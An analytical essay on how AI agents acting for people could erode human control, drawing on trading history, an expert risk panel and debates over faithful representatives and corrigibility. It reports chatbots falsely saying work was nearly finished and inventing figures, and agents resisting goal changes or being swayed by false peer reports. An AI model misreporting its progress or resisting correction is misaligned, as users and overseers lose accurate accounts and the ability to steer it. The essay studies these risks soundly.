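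Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, which scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. It was also not among the five that experts most often named as a top concern. The panel still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with the additional measures.

Power centralisation, meaning that AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands, ranked higher on both lists. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from it at 18% without new safeguards and 11% with them. This gives only limited support to Davidson's view that concentrated power is the likelier danger, because the panel looked five years ahead, while Davidson and Kulveit were arguing about a process that could take decades. The scale also suits sudden disasters better. It has levels for deaths, lost money and violated rights, but none for people who keep their rights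 and income and can no longer influence what their agents agree to. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may find it harder to place gradual social changes on such a scale.

The probabilities may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, and domain experts often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Some panelists had also put themselves forward, and the more worried specialists may have been more likely to do so.

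The written comments show that the experts had quite different harms in mind. One feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents but depend on them too much to switch them off. Another was thinking of suicides and of lonely people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. A third imagined everyone delegating decisions to tools owned by the same two companies. A single score that combines these fears reveals little about any of them, and only the first is clearly about agents dealing with other agents.

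The experts also disagreed about who should act. One regarded the user as primarily responsible and put most hope in AI literacy and critical thinking when delegating. Another raised the rating for developers to "primarily responsible", because their design determines, before anyone starts using the product, how much autonomy people keep. For most risks, the panel assigned the main responsibility to developers and governments, and at most a moderate share to users. Saeri and colleagues think more data won't resolve such disagreements, because they are largely about values.

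The evidence from Claude Code partly supports both sides. Users who know their subject do better, which favours education. But new users mostly approve each action at least partly because that is the default setting, so a developer can change how millions of people supervise their agents by changing it. Neither education nor better design would help much against the first expert's fear, because each user would still control only one agent among millions.

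### Feeling capable and being in control

The panel's definition of lost agency includes both feeling disempowered and actually having less control, and either can happen without the other. Beacock and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the research firm Gemic, studied the feeling of disempowerment. Between April and June 2025, their 51 participants in the United States, Germany and Singapore kept diaries, gave interviews and let researchers watch them at home or at work.

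They most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. They felt better at finishing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. A smaller number felt better able to deal with complex systems and institutions. A parent in Singapore who had known nothing about support for autistic children used AI to judge whether clinicians deserved their reputations, and no longer felt that things were out of control.

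Some of these gains may well be real. The woman who drafted her emails with AI said that her colleagues took her more seriously and that her pay had risen. But crediting AI for this was her own judgment, and the study had no comparison group. It also recruited only daily chatbot users, so it left out people who had tried chatbots and given up.

Mistakes did little to discourage these users. A business owner in her thirties asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. An American medical student was frustrated when a chatbot invented a key figure in its investment advice, but he later laughed off the mistake and became no more cautious, saying, "It isn't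 supposed to be reliable."

This is a problem for Krier's argument that users will abandon agents that serve them badly. People may judge an agent by how capable it makes them feel overall, and forgive a failure even when they notice it. The business owner noticed because the presentation was missing. A tenant whose agent accepted a poor lease would have a lease after little effort, and might reasonably feel that things had gone well. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent were about as satisfied as the others.

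The study also found that people with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains, perhaps because they had the most to gain. They are also least able to afford a lease with a heavy exit fee, so it matters a great deal whether their sense of control is accurate.

People can also have more control than they feel they have. Someone who has turned off every approval prompt may feel like a bystander, even though her agent is rejecting leases whose exit fees exceed the limit she set.

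Researchers could test whether people know how much their instructions affect what their agents do. They could run the same simulated negotiation many times using a tenant's instructions, with and without her limit on the fee, and measure how much the offers change. Before showing her the results, they would ask how much difference she thought the limit had made. If tenants' guesses bore no relation to the measured effect, surveys in which people say they feel in control of their agents would be very weak evidence that they are.

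Such a test would cover only a tenant's control over her own agent. Many of the participants who felt more capable in their own lives were pessimistic about AI's effects on society. A German actor and writer who used AI every day and had no plans to stop described "a feeling of powerlessness" about those effects.

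## Financial markets where programs already trade with programs

Finance is an easier place to study whether people can control a whole system of agents, because investors handed most of their trading to software years ago. Most of these programs lack an AI agent's range of abilities, but they act on behalf of others, deal with one another and trade too fast for anyone to watch.

### From an investor to a market maker

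Suppose a saver buys 50 shares in a phone app. Her broker's software sends the order to an exchange, or to a trading firm that fills it from its own holdings. The seller is often a market maker, a firm whose programs constantly offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The market maker earns the difference between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread, and other traders pay it.

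A pension fund selling a million shares can't find enough buyers at once, and a single huge order would push the price down, so it uses an execution program to split the order into small pieces and sell them over several hours. Market makers' programs buy many of these pieces and soon resell them. Arbitrage programs compare the prices of related products, buying the cheaper ones and selling the more expensive ones, so a fall in one market quickly spreads to others. People still decide what to trade and what instructions to give the programs, but nobody has to approve individual trades.

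Estimates of the automated share of trading depend on what they count. Algorithms made nearly 70% of futures and options trades on India's National Stock Exchange in the year to March 2025 and 57% of share trades that April, according to exchange data cited in NiftyTrader's *Algos Take Over*. Computers inside the exchange's data centre accounted for a record 43.4% of share turnover in the financial year that began in April 2026, according to TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* describes an older official study of eight US futures markets, in which only livestock was less than 70% automated.

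There are too many orders for people to watch each one. Figures in *Equity market data for quarter ending June 2026* (2026), from the Australian regulator ASIC, imply about 30 million orders a day on the country's share markets, or more than a thousand a second.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what traders call the flash crash. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

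At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It finished in 20 minutes. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

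At this stage, the company could monitor and direct its sale. The New York Times reported that Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but that the seller, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed Financial, chose the settings.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrage programs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

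This trading made the fund's program sell faster. With a target of 9% of the previous minute's volume, the program would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands. If other programs then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, the target would rise to 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to keep any. Each firm could still follow its own position and switch off its own programs, but as prices fell, it could not easily tell how much of the selling was a reaction to other programs.

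In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 E-mini contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7%. No person could have understood this in time to intervene, but people had given the exchange's software a rule in advance, and at 2:45:28 it paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

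The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the rest while prices were recovering, so the size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself. It also mattered whether buyers were willing to trade.

The pause did not cover individual shares, where many firms' own safeguards had stopped their programs so that staff could assess the situation. Staff wondered whether their data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether they had missed news of a disaster. Some firms traded by hand but couldn't keep up, and a significant number withdrew. People had regained control of their own programs, but their cautious decisions left even fewer buyers. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that market makers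 had posted to satisfy a rule. By about 3:00 p.m., most prices were back to normal.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days. This is compatible with the regulators' account, since the same fast selling may do no harm until buyers are scarce. The exchange's owner, CME Group, said its markets had functioned properly. That is defensible for the futures exchange, where the safeguard worked, but not for the stock market, which fell after futures did.

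People could not follow the crash properly until it was over. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 12 days after the crash and the full findings to 30 September, almost five months after it.

### What happened to small investors

Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls to a certain price. An ordinary stop-loss order sets no minimum price for the sale itself, so when the crash triggered these orders, the software sold to the remaining buyers however low their bids were. Trading firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves instead sent most of them to the exchanges, which added to the selling there.

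That evening, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. This covered more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors. An investor whose $40 share had sold for $15 got it back, but if it had sold for $20, the price was only 50% away, so the sale stood and she lost half the share's value. A stop-loss order with a minimum price would have protected her, although the share might then have gone unsold in a lasting crash.

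Automation seems to have helped investors on ordinary days. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithmic trading improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld's *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) gives reason to think automation caused some of the improvement. It uses the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automated price quotes in 2003, which reached some shares earlier than others, and finds that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, particularly for large companies.

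These findings are about investors in general. A small investor's total cost also includes brokers' fees, which have fallen partly for other reasons. MMI, which represents automated trading firms, says US markets offer small investors the lowest-cost trading, but its members benefit if regulators believe this. The spread is now small. At ASIC's average spread for the 200 largest Australian shares in June 2026, buying $10,000 worth and selling them again would cost about $10.

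Part of that cost may come from a race between professional firms. Suppose a market maker offers a share at $10.00 and news makes it worth $10.02. The market maker's program tries to withdraw the offer before other firms' programs can buy at the old price. The market maker charges everyone a wider spread to cover its losses when it is too slow.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade. They found about one race a minute for each large British share, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

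If the same percentage applied to the Australian example, the saver would gain less than $2. So a large gap in agent quality can persist among professionals while costing each outsider very little. This is encouraging for the equal-footing answer, but it depends on the saver having access to the same public price as everyone else. The same reasoning doesn't extend to a tenant, who misses out on the apartment entirely if another agent gets there first.

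### Control without watching every trade

Nobody follows individual trades as they happen, but people still have several ways to influence the market. The most direct is the circuit breaker, an automatic pause when prices move too far. The SEC introduced circuit breakers for every S&P 500 stock after the 2010 crash. The futures exchange CME has also refined its own pauses. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) describes several ten-second pauses during which the exchange accepted orders with a price limit but rejected orders to buy or sell at any available price.

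People can control trading only to the extent that they have the authority and information to do so, and a pause in one market can cause trouble in another. According to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, the Bank of England thought pauses on the Chicago exchange might have amplified a sudden fall in sterling in October 2016. The exchange's owner could see most trading in both US government bonds and the related futures, but no regulator could.

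Limits also constrain programs before anything goes wrong. Position limits cap how many contracts a trader may hold. Markets Media's *CFTC Weighs Automated Trading* describes US rules that require firms that guarantee customers' trades to set risk limits for every account and use software to check automated orders against them. But limits that protect one firm don't necessarily protect the market. In 2010, high-frequency traders kept their holdings small by selling as prices fell.

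Regulators don't always get the rules they want. In 2015, the CFTC proposed risk controls for trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges. The proposal received 54 comment letters, and the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records that the agency eventually dropped it.

Legal liability gives firms a reason to supervise programs they can't watch continuously. Most market participants the IMF asked about AI in 2024 considered a "human in the loop" essential, partly because of liability and regulation. They also rejected trading strategies that no human understood. Individuals can face prosecution too, though slowly. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with using a program to place large E-mini futures orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the 2010 flash crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but experts still disagree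 about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

This record counts against the strongest version of the shared-risk answer, in which people lose control once dealings become too fast and complex to follow. Investors could no longer follow each trade, but institutions could still stop trading, cancel the worst trades, investigate and change the rules. Under the definition used for hollowed-out oversight, people partly lost the ability to follow what was happening but kept much of their ability to steer it. The record gives weaker support to the equal-footing answer, because exchanges and regulators did almost all of this steering on the saver's behalf.

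More capable trading software could make the task harder. The IMF warns that AI strategies might all react to a shock in the same way or shut down together, and it recommends checking whether circuit breakers suit faster price moves. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, issued guidance in February 2026 on supervising algorithmic trading, including the use of AI, because national authorities differed in how they checked firms' controls and testing.

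### Why a lease is harder to supervise than a futures contract

The fund's instructions to its program in 2010 fit in one sentence, and a programmer could have simulated their effects in a falling market. They still produced a result that the fund surely didn't want. An agent looking for an apartment has to weigh rent against noise, distance, exit fees and much else, so its user would find it harder to foresee the results of her instructions.

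E-mini contracts with the same expiry date are also identical, so an investor can compare her price with everyone else's at that second. The tenant can't do this because apartments differ. An exchange can cancel a mistaken trade without much damage to anyone's life, but cancelling the tenant's lease a month after she moved in could leave her with nowhere to live.

Regulators of share markets also have a common record to work from. ASIC's surveillance system captures all orders and trades in Australian shares, according to its *Equity market data for quarter ending December 2025*. ESMA used firms' transaction reports to map European share trading from 2022 to 2025. AI agents negotiating rentals could do so by private message on dozens of platforms, and no authority collects those messages. The typical city also lacks a housing regulator with the staff and powers to reconstruct what thousands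 of agents did on one bad night and order changes to all of them. The next market that people delegate to software would need similar records and regulators before the financial precedent could offer much reassurance.

Rental markets have one advantage because almost nothing about a lease needs to happen in seconds. A 24-hour rule for offers would therefore inconvenience tenants and landlords little, whereas a similar delay on a stock exchange would make it much harder for investors to react to news.

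## Whether a faithful agent for every person would keep people in control

In 2010, exchanges and regulators exercised most of the control on small investors' behalf. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests giving each person an AI representative that works only for them in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). The "intelligence curse" is the worry that states and companies will neglect people whose labour they no longer need. Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and presents its proposals as quick guesses, but they prompted a direct debate on whether faithful agents would be enough.

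### What the representative would do

The representative would advise the tenant and act for her under her direction. If she owned shares in a company, it would warn her when shareholders were losing control of it. It would also warn her if voters were about to lose control of a government. Unless she asked it not to, it would point out when she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the problem if everyone had a representative that could compete with other AI systems, and got it before losing their power. He isn't sure that good representatives would arrive in time.

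Part of the plan is to copy whatever works for the powerful, which Greenblatt calls "strategy stealing". If a large fund's AI finds an investment that earns 7% a year, the tenant's AI can put her $10,000 in it too, and her wealth keeps pace with the fund's. Copying does nothing for someone without savings, because it only preserves the share of wealth a person already has. A commenter on Kulveit's later reply adds that large fortunes tend to earn higher returns, because some investments need a lot of capital. If the tenant earned 4% while the fund earned 7%, her wealth relative to the fund's would fall by 57% in 30 years.

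Greenblatt says little about how representatives would bargain together, but Krier describes one method. Neighbours privately tell their agents the smallest payment they would accept to put up with something like a noisy café. Software combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same payment. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because a high figure doesn't raise their payment and may prevent the deal.

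That is false under some versions of the rule. Suppose three households would accept $100, $200 and $300 a month, all three must agree, and each gets what the most reluctant one demands. If all three answer truthfully, the café pays $900 a month. But if it would have paid up to $1,200, the third household can ask for $350 and get it. Krier would also charge a fee to people who regularly name very high prices, but faithful agents would look for the highest figure that avoids the fee.

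Greenblatt wants AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models so that people can get loyal agents. Independent inspectors would check the access, or companies would hand copies of their models to secure third parties. Many firms could then compete to offer agents that serve their users, much as rival phone companies can sell service over one network. The AI companies would still be paid, but they would lose much of their say over how people use the models. Some limits would have to stay, above all on help with biological weapons. One commenter objected that retraining doesn't give the public the advanced models that companies keep for themselves. Greenblatt's partial answer is to press companies to release models more often.

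A loyal agent also needs a rule for disagreements with its user. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws on political theory's distinction between a delegate, who does what constituents would do themselves, and a trustee, who follows their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would follow his own judgement. If the tenant wants an apartment for its balcony but can't really afford the exit fee, a delegate would sign the lease and a trustee would refuse. Greenblatt's representative is closer to a delegate that argues back. A trustee might protect her better, but every refusal would take some control away from her.

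### An agent that stays open to correction

An AI agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist when people change its goals or shut it down. Designers can't assume an agent will be corrigible, because an agent pursuing almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if someone changes the goal. Supporters of corrigibility argue that a corrigible agent would extend its user's abilities and leave her in charge. If they are right, she can hand the negotiation to an agent without giving up her authority over it.

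*Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* makes the related suggestion that corrigibility may be much the same as being a good tool. A good drill lets its user feel when the resistance suddenly rises. Without that feedback, small mistakes end in stripped screws and cracked wood. So a good tool nearly always has to let its user see what is happening and correct it, which correspond closely to following and steering.

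A corrigible agent would accept the tenant's correction immediately, but she would not know to make one, because a bad exit fee is not obvious the way a jammed drill is.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds on the off-switch game, a mathematical model in which an AI can go ahead with a plan or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: deference to people, preserving their access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. They are weighted so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. An agent built this way would not ignore the tenant's order to stop, however much rent it could save by continuing. The proof is exact for a single round, and Nayebi extends the guarantees to longer tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation. This is progress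 on what corrigibility requires, but the guarantees hold only for an agent that has these goals in this order, and developers still have to train one.

Even perfect faithfulness would ensure only that each agent serves its own principal. A commenter on *Against Corrigibility* worries most about competition among groups of people, with each group commanding a corrigible superintelligence. Each group could have complete control of its own AI and still be unable to leave an arms race.

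### Kulveit's reply, step by step

Kulveit answered Greenblatt four days later, in June 2025. He assumed loyal agents would exist and asked who besides individuals would have them. He imagined that individuals hold 60% of the world's power to pursue goals, companies 20% and states 20%. If only individuals got AI representatives, the shares held by companies and states would shrink. But he found it strange to expect AI companies to build loyal agents for everyone and none for themselves or the government. The percentages are invented, but this step is the best supported of the four, since businesses already use agents widely.

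Kulveit also expects richer people and companies to buy more capable agents. Everyone might get an agent of some minimum quality, but a company could run a much stronger model and use far more computing power on each problem. The trading experiments with people give this some support. Better models got better prices in Anthropic's office market, though only by a few dollars, but they made little difference in the car negotiations of Imas and colleagues. Neither experiment tested a private person's agent against a large company's.

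Rich companies already hire better lawyers than tenants do, but Kulveit argues that AI would make things worse by freeing companies from the limits of relying on human brains. Departments now lose information, decisions wait for meetings, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit even a company's best person. An individual would gain less, because one brain already runs one person's affairs fairly well. Kulveit would bet that it is easier to "upload" Google than an individual.

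Kulveit acknowledges that this step rests on intuition. He says it isn't clear how differences in thinking power affect the bargains people can reach, and that a theory of this would be valuable. His research group tried to study the question by having AI systems negotiate with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

Whether a faithful agent for every person would keep people in control probably depends on what the parties are fighting over. If a tenant would pay up to $2,500 in rent and the landlord would accept $2,200, even a brilliant agent for the landlord can gain at most the $300 difference, provided that the tenant's agent refuses to go above $2,500 and she has somewhere else to live. Lawsuits and lobbying have no such ceiling, so a company that can search every past judgment for a useful precedent, or draft a thousand amendments to a housing bill, might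 gain much more from extra computing power than it could from haggling over one lease.

In the last step, Kulveit supposes that companies may have more representatives than a person but not better ones. A company can design its agents to share information and pursue one plan, while a thousand tenants' agents serve a thousand people who want different things. The simulations give mixed evidence on how easily agents coordinate. Sellers' agents matched one another's prices without a private channel, which suggests that coordination can be easy even between rivals. But groups of agents that each held part of the facts made worse choices than a single agent that had them all, so a company with thousands of agents may keep some of its old problems with sharing information.

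Kulveit concludes that representatives would help, but that people would also need something like a state that is aligned with empowering its citizens.

### What the other side can answer

A commenter on Kulveit's reply argued that representatives can coordinate people too, and that agents whose users share values could do this much better than human negotiators, so companies would not have all the coordination power. This is plausible where users want nearly the same thing. Ten thousand tenants can easily agree that broken heating should be repaired within a week, but they may disagree about whether to accept higher rents in return.

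The second answer is that representatives would warn people about failing institutions. Greenblatt gives shareholders and voters as examples, and Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an AI representing each person's political interests could fix many problems of oversight. Nobody has tested this with real institutions. The idea also depends on people acting on the warnings, and a tenant warned that the city council has become dependent on its software wouldn't learn from the warning what to do about it.

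The third is equal provision by the state. A commenter on Kulveit's reply describes a government-run system in which every citizen gets an equally powerful representative with that citizen's values. The representatives debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. The commenter agrees with Kulveit about an open market, and adds that wealthy people would buy smarter agents and reckless people would give theirs more freedom. The proposal therefore works only if the government bans competing private agents. This is a very serious drawback, because people would then depend on the state for the tool they need to resist it.

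A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that as long as AI needs skilled users, corporate lawyers and government departments will get more out of it than a busy person with no expertise. By the time the user's skill no longer matters, the commenter said, AI will also be able to do most people's jobs, and they will already have lost their bargaining power. The argument leaves out the time in between. Tenants with basic knowledge could use agents effectively before agents replaced all of their labour, and the records from Claude Code suggest that a little expertise brings much of the benefit. But nobody knows how long that period would last.

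The same commenter asked what a representative could do for a worker who is outclassed by robots and has nothing to trade. That worker and millions in the same position would still be able to vote. A representative could help them organise and show them which policy would protect them. Greenblatt's proposal thus depends on elections still deciding who governs, and therefore on the kind of state that Kulveit says people need.

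The commenter also feared that governments would capture the system by requiring every agent to obey the law before its user, and then rewriting the law. Another reply pointed out that the powerful have different aims, and that some parties, companies or agencies would defend independent agents because it helped them against a rival. Neither side offered evidence, but the history of broadcasting and the press gives examples of both outcomes.

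In Krier's plan, the law sets the outer limits on an agent, the provider's terms of service set narrower ones, and the user's wishes govern only what is left. Most people would want the legal limits, which stop a neighbour's agent from arranging a fraud. But even a "faithful" agent would be faithful only within limits that other people can change, and the tenant can influence those limits only together with other citizens.

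### Perfect agents and a bad result

Suppose each person and company has an agent that is completely faithful and equally capable. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses game theory to explain why people could still get an outcome that none of them wants. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no participant can do better by changing only their own choice. The social optimum, the outcome with the largest total gain, may not be a Nash equilibrium, and then at least one participant can do better by leaving it.

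For example, 100 tenants want 50 identical apartments. The standard lease includes a right to leave early, which is worth $300 to each tenant and costs a landlord $100. An apartment with that right is worth $2,000 to a tenant compared with looking elsewhere, and $1,700 without it. Landlords naturally prefer applicants who give up the right, and choose at random among equals. The tenant's expected gain is:

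| | She keeps the right | She gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **The other 99 keep it** | $1,000 | $1,700 |
| **The other 99 give it up** | $0 | $850 |

Giving up the right is better for her whatever the others do, so a faithful agent gives it up. All the other agents reason the same way, so each tenant's expected gain falls from $1,000 to $850. Together the tenants lose $15,000, while landlords gain only $5,000. No agent made a mistake or disobeyed anyone, and a more capable agent would reach the same answer faster.

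Krier would expect the agents to form a coalition here. They could agree within seconds that everyone keeps the right, with a penalty of more than $700 for breaking the agreement, because a tenant gains $700 by being the only one to give it up. But the penalty does not bind tenants who never joined. If ten stay outside, they take the first ten apartments and the 90 members compete for the other 40. Each member can then expect $889, which is still better than the $850 they could expect without the agreement. With 14 outsiders, members can expect only $837 and would do better to abandon the agreement. Each outsider gets $1,700. So the best outcome for each faithful agent's user is that other tenants form a coalition and the user stays out of it.

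Easy communication removes the difficulty of forming a coalition, but not the reason to stay outside it. A law that made the right impossible to give up would leave no tenant outside. *Institutional AI* argues for institutions that change the payoffs in this way, and here the institution would be a single line in the housing code. The law would also stop a tenant who never plans to leave early from trading the right for lower rent, so the city would have to decide whether the protection was worth that loss.

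Evidence from actual AI agents is less clear-cut. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competition may also push such agents towards aggressive behaviour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that each took an acceptable position when asked alone could collectively adopt the opposite one by following the majority. They kept it even after the researchers stopped manipulating the group. False reports of other agents' views might have a similar effect on a single agent. If so, a landlord could weaken a tenant's agent by telling it that thousands of others had already accepted the exit fee.

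These experiments don't test perfect agents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses such studies to argue that alignment doesn't carry over from individuals to groups, but it concedes that the studies define alignment differently and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. An agent that gives up its position because others disagree may not have been very faithful. The case against perfect agents therefore rests mainly on arguments like the one about the 100 tenants.

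Platforms could prevent some of the copying. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market in which agents follow early signals and ignore minority views. The operator could delay showing the overall result, or reward agents for bringing in different information. A rental platform could similarly hide how many other agents had accepted a clause.

A faithful agent can also reduce the choices of people it doesn't serve. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simple grid worlds where a user and a bystander each walked to their own goals, boxes blocked their way, and an assistant could move the boxes. They trained the assistant to increase only the user's "empowerment", a measure of how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. A bystander has high empowerment if he can choose among four doors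 that lead to different rooms, and none if boxes force him into the same room whatever he does.

The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grid worlds, depending on the conditions, compared with a reference assistant, such as one that moved at random. Its goal did not include harming anyone, but its training gave no weight to the bystander. More capable assistants were not always more harmful. The goal that the researchers gave the assistant made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same, which is hopeful because developers can choose a goal that leaves other people more control.

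The bystander had no assistant and did not learn to respond, so the experiment is closer to a town where half the people have agents than to one where everybody does. Yang and colleagues did not test what would happen if the bystander had an assistant too. The two assistants might clear both paths, or each might keep moving boxes the other had just moved.

### Preferences that the agents helped to form

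A faithful agent does what its user wants, but talking to the agent may change what she wants. Obadia describes representatives that continuously align to their users' preferences. If an agent suggests leases to a tenant, explains them, summarises the alternatives and then learns from her choice, it is partly learning from its own influence. Even an honest agent may lead her to care mostly about rent if it always mentions the rent first and the exit fee last.

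Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* makes a much broader version of this argument. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, the dead would rise and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The belief died out because it ruined the community that held it. Kulveit argues that ideas spreading mainly between AI systems would not face this limit, just as a virus that lives mostly in one species can keep spreading even if it kills another. Money and votes would not help people whose preferences such ideas had captured, since the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

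One commenter objected that most ideas don't need Xhosa people in order to spread, yet there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Another asked why ideas that don't depend on people would be hostile to them rather than just indifferent. When asked for concrete cases, Kulveit gave examples such as people giving their wealth to AI "successors", or an AI-made culture that slowly restricts human freedom in the name of preventing harm. A critic replied that many people already use their money badly by their own standards, and that giving it to AIs would be more of the same.

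In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, while those who choose what helps them will do well and be copied by others. This copying should correct habits that have quick and obvious results. It would work less well for a lease clause that everyone has accepted, because nobody would have a better one to copy.

The claim that agents could capture people's preferences on a large scale is still speculation, but smaller precautions make sense anyway. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally prompt users to reflect on how they are using them. The tenant's agent might show her the wishes she wrote down before her first search and ask whether she still agrees. It could also show her one lease a month that it would not otherwise have recommended. Neither step would prove that her preferences were her own, but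 she would at least keep seeing alternatives.

### Limits, records and other safeguards

Sienicki and Sienicki say that people have meaningful influence if suitable institutions let them shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI. This standard is useful for judging other safeguards, several of which would help even without a perfectly faithful agent.

A person can control her own agent with spending limits and signed authorisations. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, includes both. The user signs a digital "mandate" that can set a maximum price and other conditions in advance, and others in the transaction can check the signature. This takes her a few minutes and would prevent many of the crudest errors. But if the landlord's agent can read her limit, it may charge that amount, so it would be safer for a bank to check the limit and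 tell the seller only whether the price is within it. Landlords could also get around her limit on rent by adding a separate "amenity fee". And although a signature proves that she allowed the deal, she still may not know whether it was good.

She could judge that better if developers had to disclose how good their agents are. Volunteers in Anthropic's office market didn't seem to notice that they had the weaker model, and a label showing how each model did in standard negotiations could have told them. Independent testing costs money, the results go out of date whenever a developer updates the model, and developers would train for the test. Only the user should see the label, because a landlord who knows that an applicant has a weak agent can press that applicant harder. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them information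 on accuracy, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't name renting a home, and accuracy is different from skill at bargaining.

Readable records would restore some of people's ability to follow a negotiation, though only after it ended. The most useful records would come from the platform, because an agent's own summary may leave out its mistakes. A single page could list each offer, each concession and the best alternative the agent turned down. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects that requiring AI output to be understandable to people will become more and more expensive, and that AI systems will find ways around such requirements. A lease is simple enough that the cost should stay low, but the record would contain the tenant's income and her highest offer, so a leak could harm her. Companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny could do the real bargaining in private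 messages and use the platform only for the last step. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, though these are more useful to investigators than to tenants.

Requiring human approval for certain decisions keeps people in control when it matters most, before someone does something irreversible. This would take almost no time for a tenant who signs one lease a year, but a landlord whose agent makes 200 decisions a day would need nearly 17 hours to spend five minutes on each. Mowshowitz thinks competition would make such rules very hard to enforce. Firms could hire people to approve whatever the AI suggests, and a reviewer who kept objecting and slowing things down would soon lose their job.

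California has tried to deal with the first of these problems. In 2025 it adopted rules for businesses that automate important decisions, such as those about housing. Under these rules, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Those conditions come close to following and steering. But inspectors would still have to show that a reviewer who had the authority never really used it, and the rules cover a company's decisions about people, not what a tenant's own agent does for her. Google's protocol comes closer to covering a person's own agent, since it also lets a buyer sign for the exact goods and price just before payment.

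Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting what AI systems may own so that they can't build up wealth that no person controls. These limits would work at the level of the whole economy, so a tenant would not notice the difference. The direct cost today would be small, because AI systems generally can't own property in their own name anyway. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would write the limits into law. Mowshowitz asks how anyone would stop an AI from holding cryptocurrency, or from paying a person to own things on its behalf. Countries that wanted the business could also refuse to adopt the limits. They would do even less about a more ordinary problem, in which people legally own a company but don't steer it because they approve everything its software proposes.

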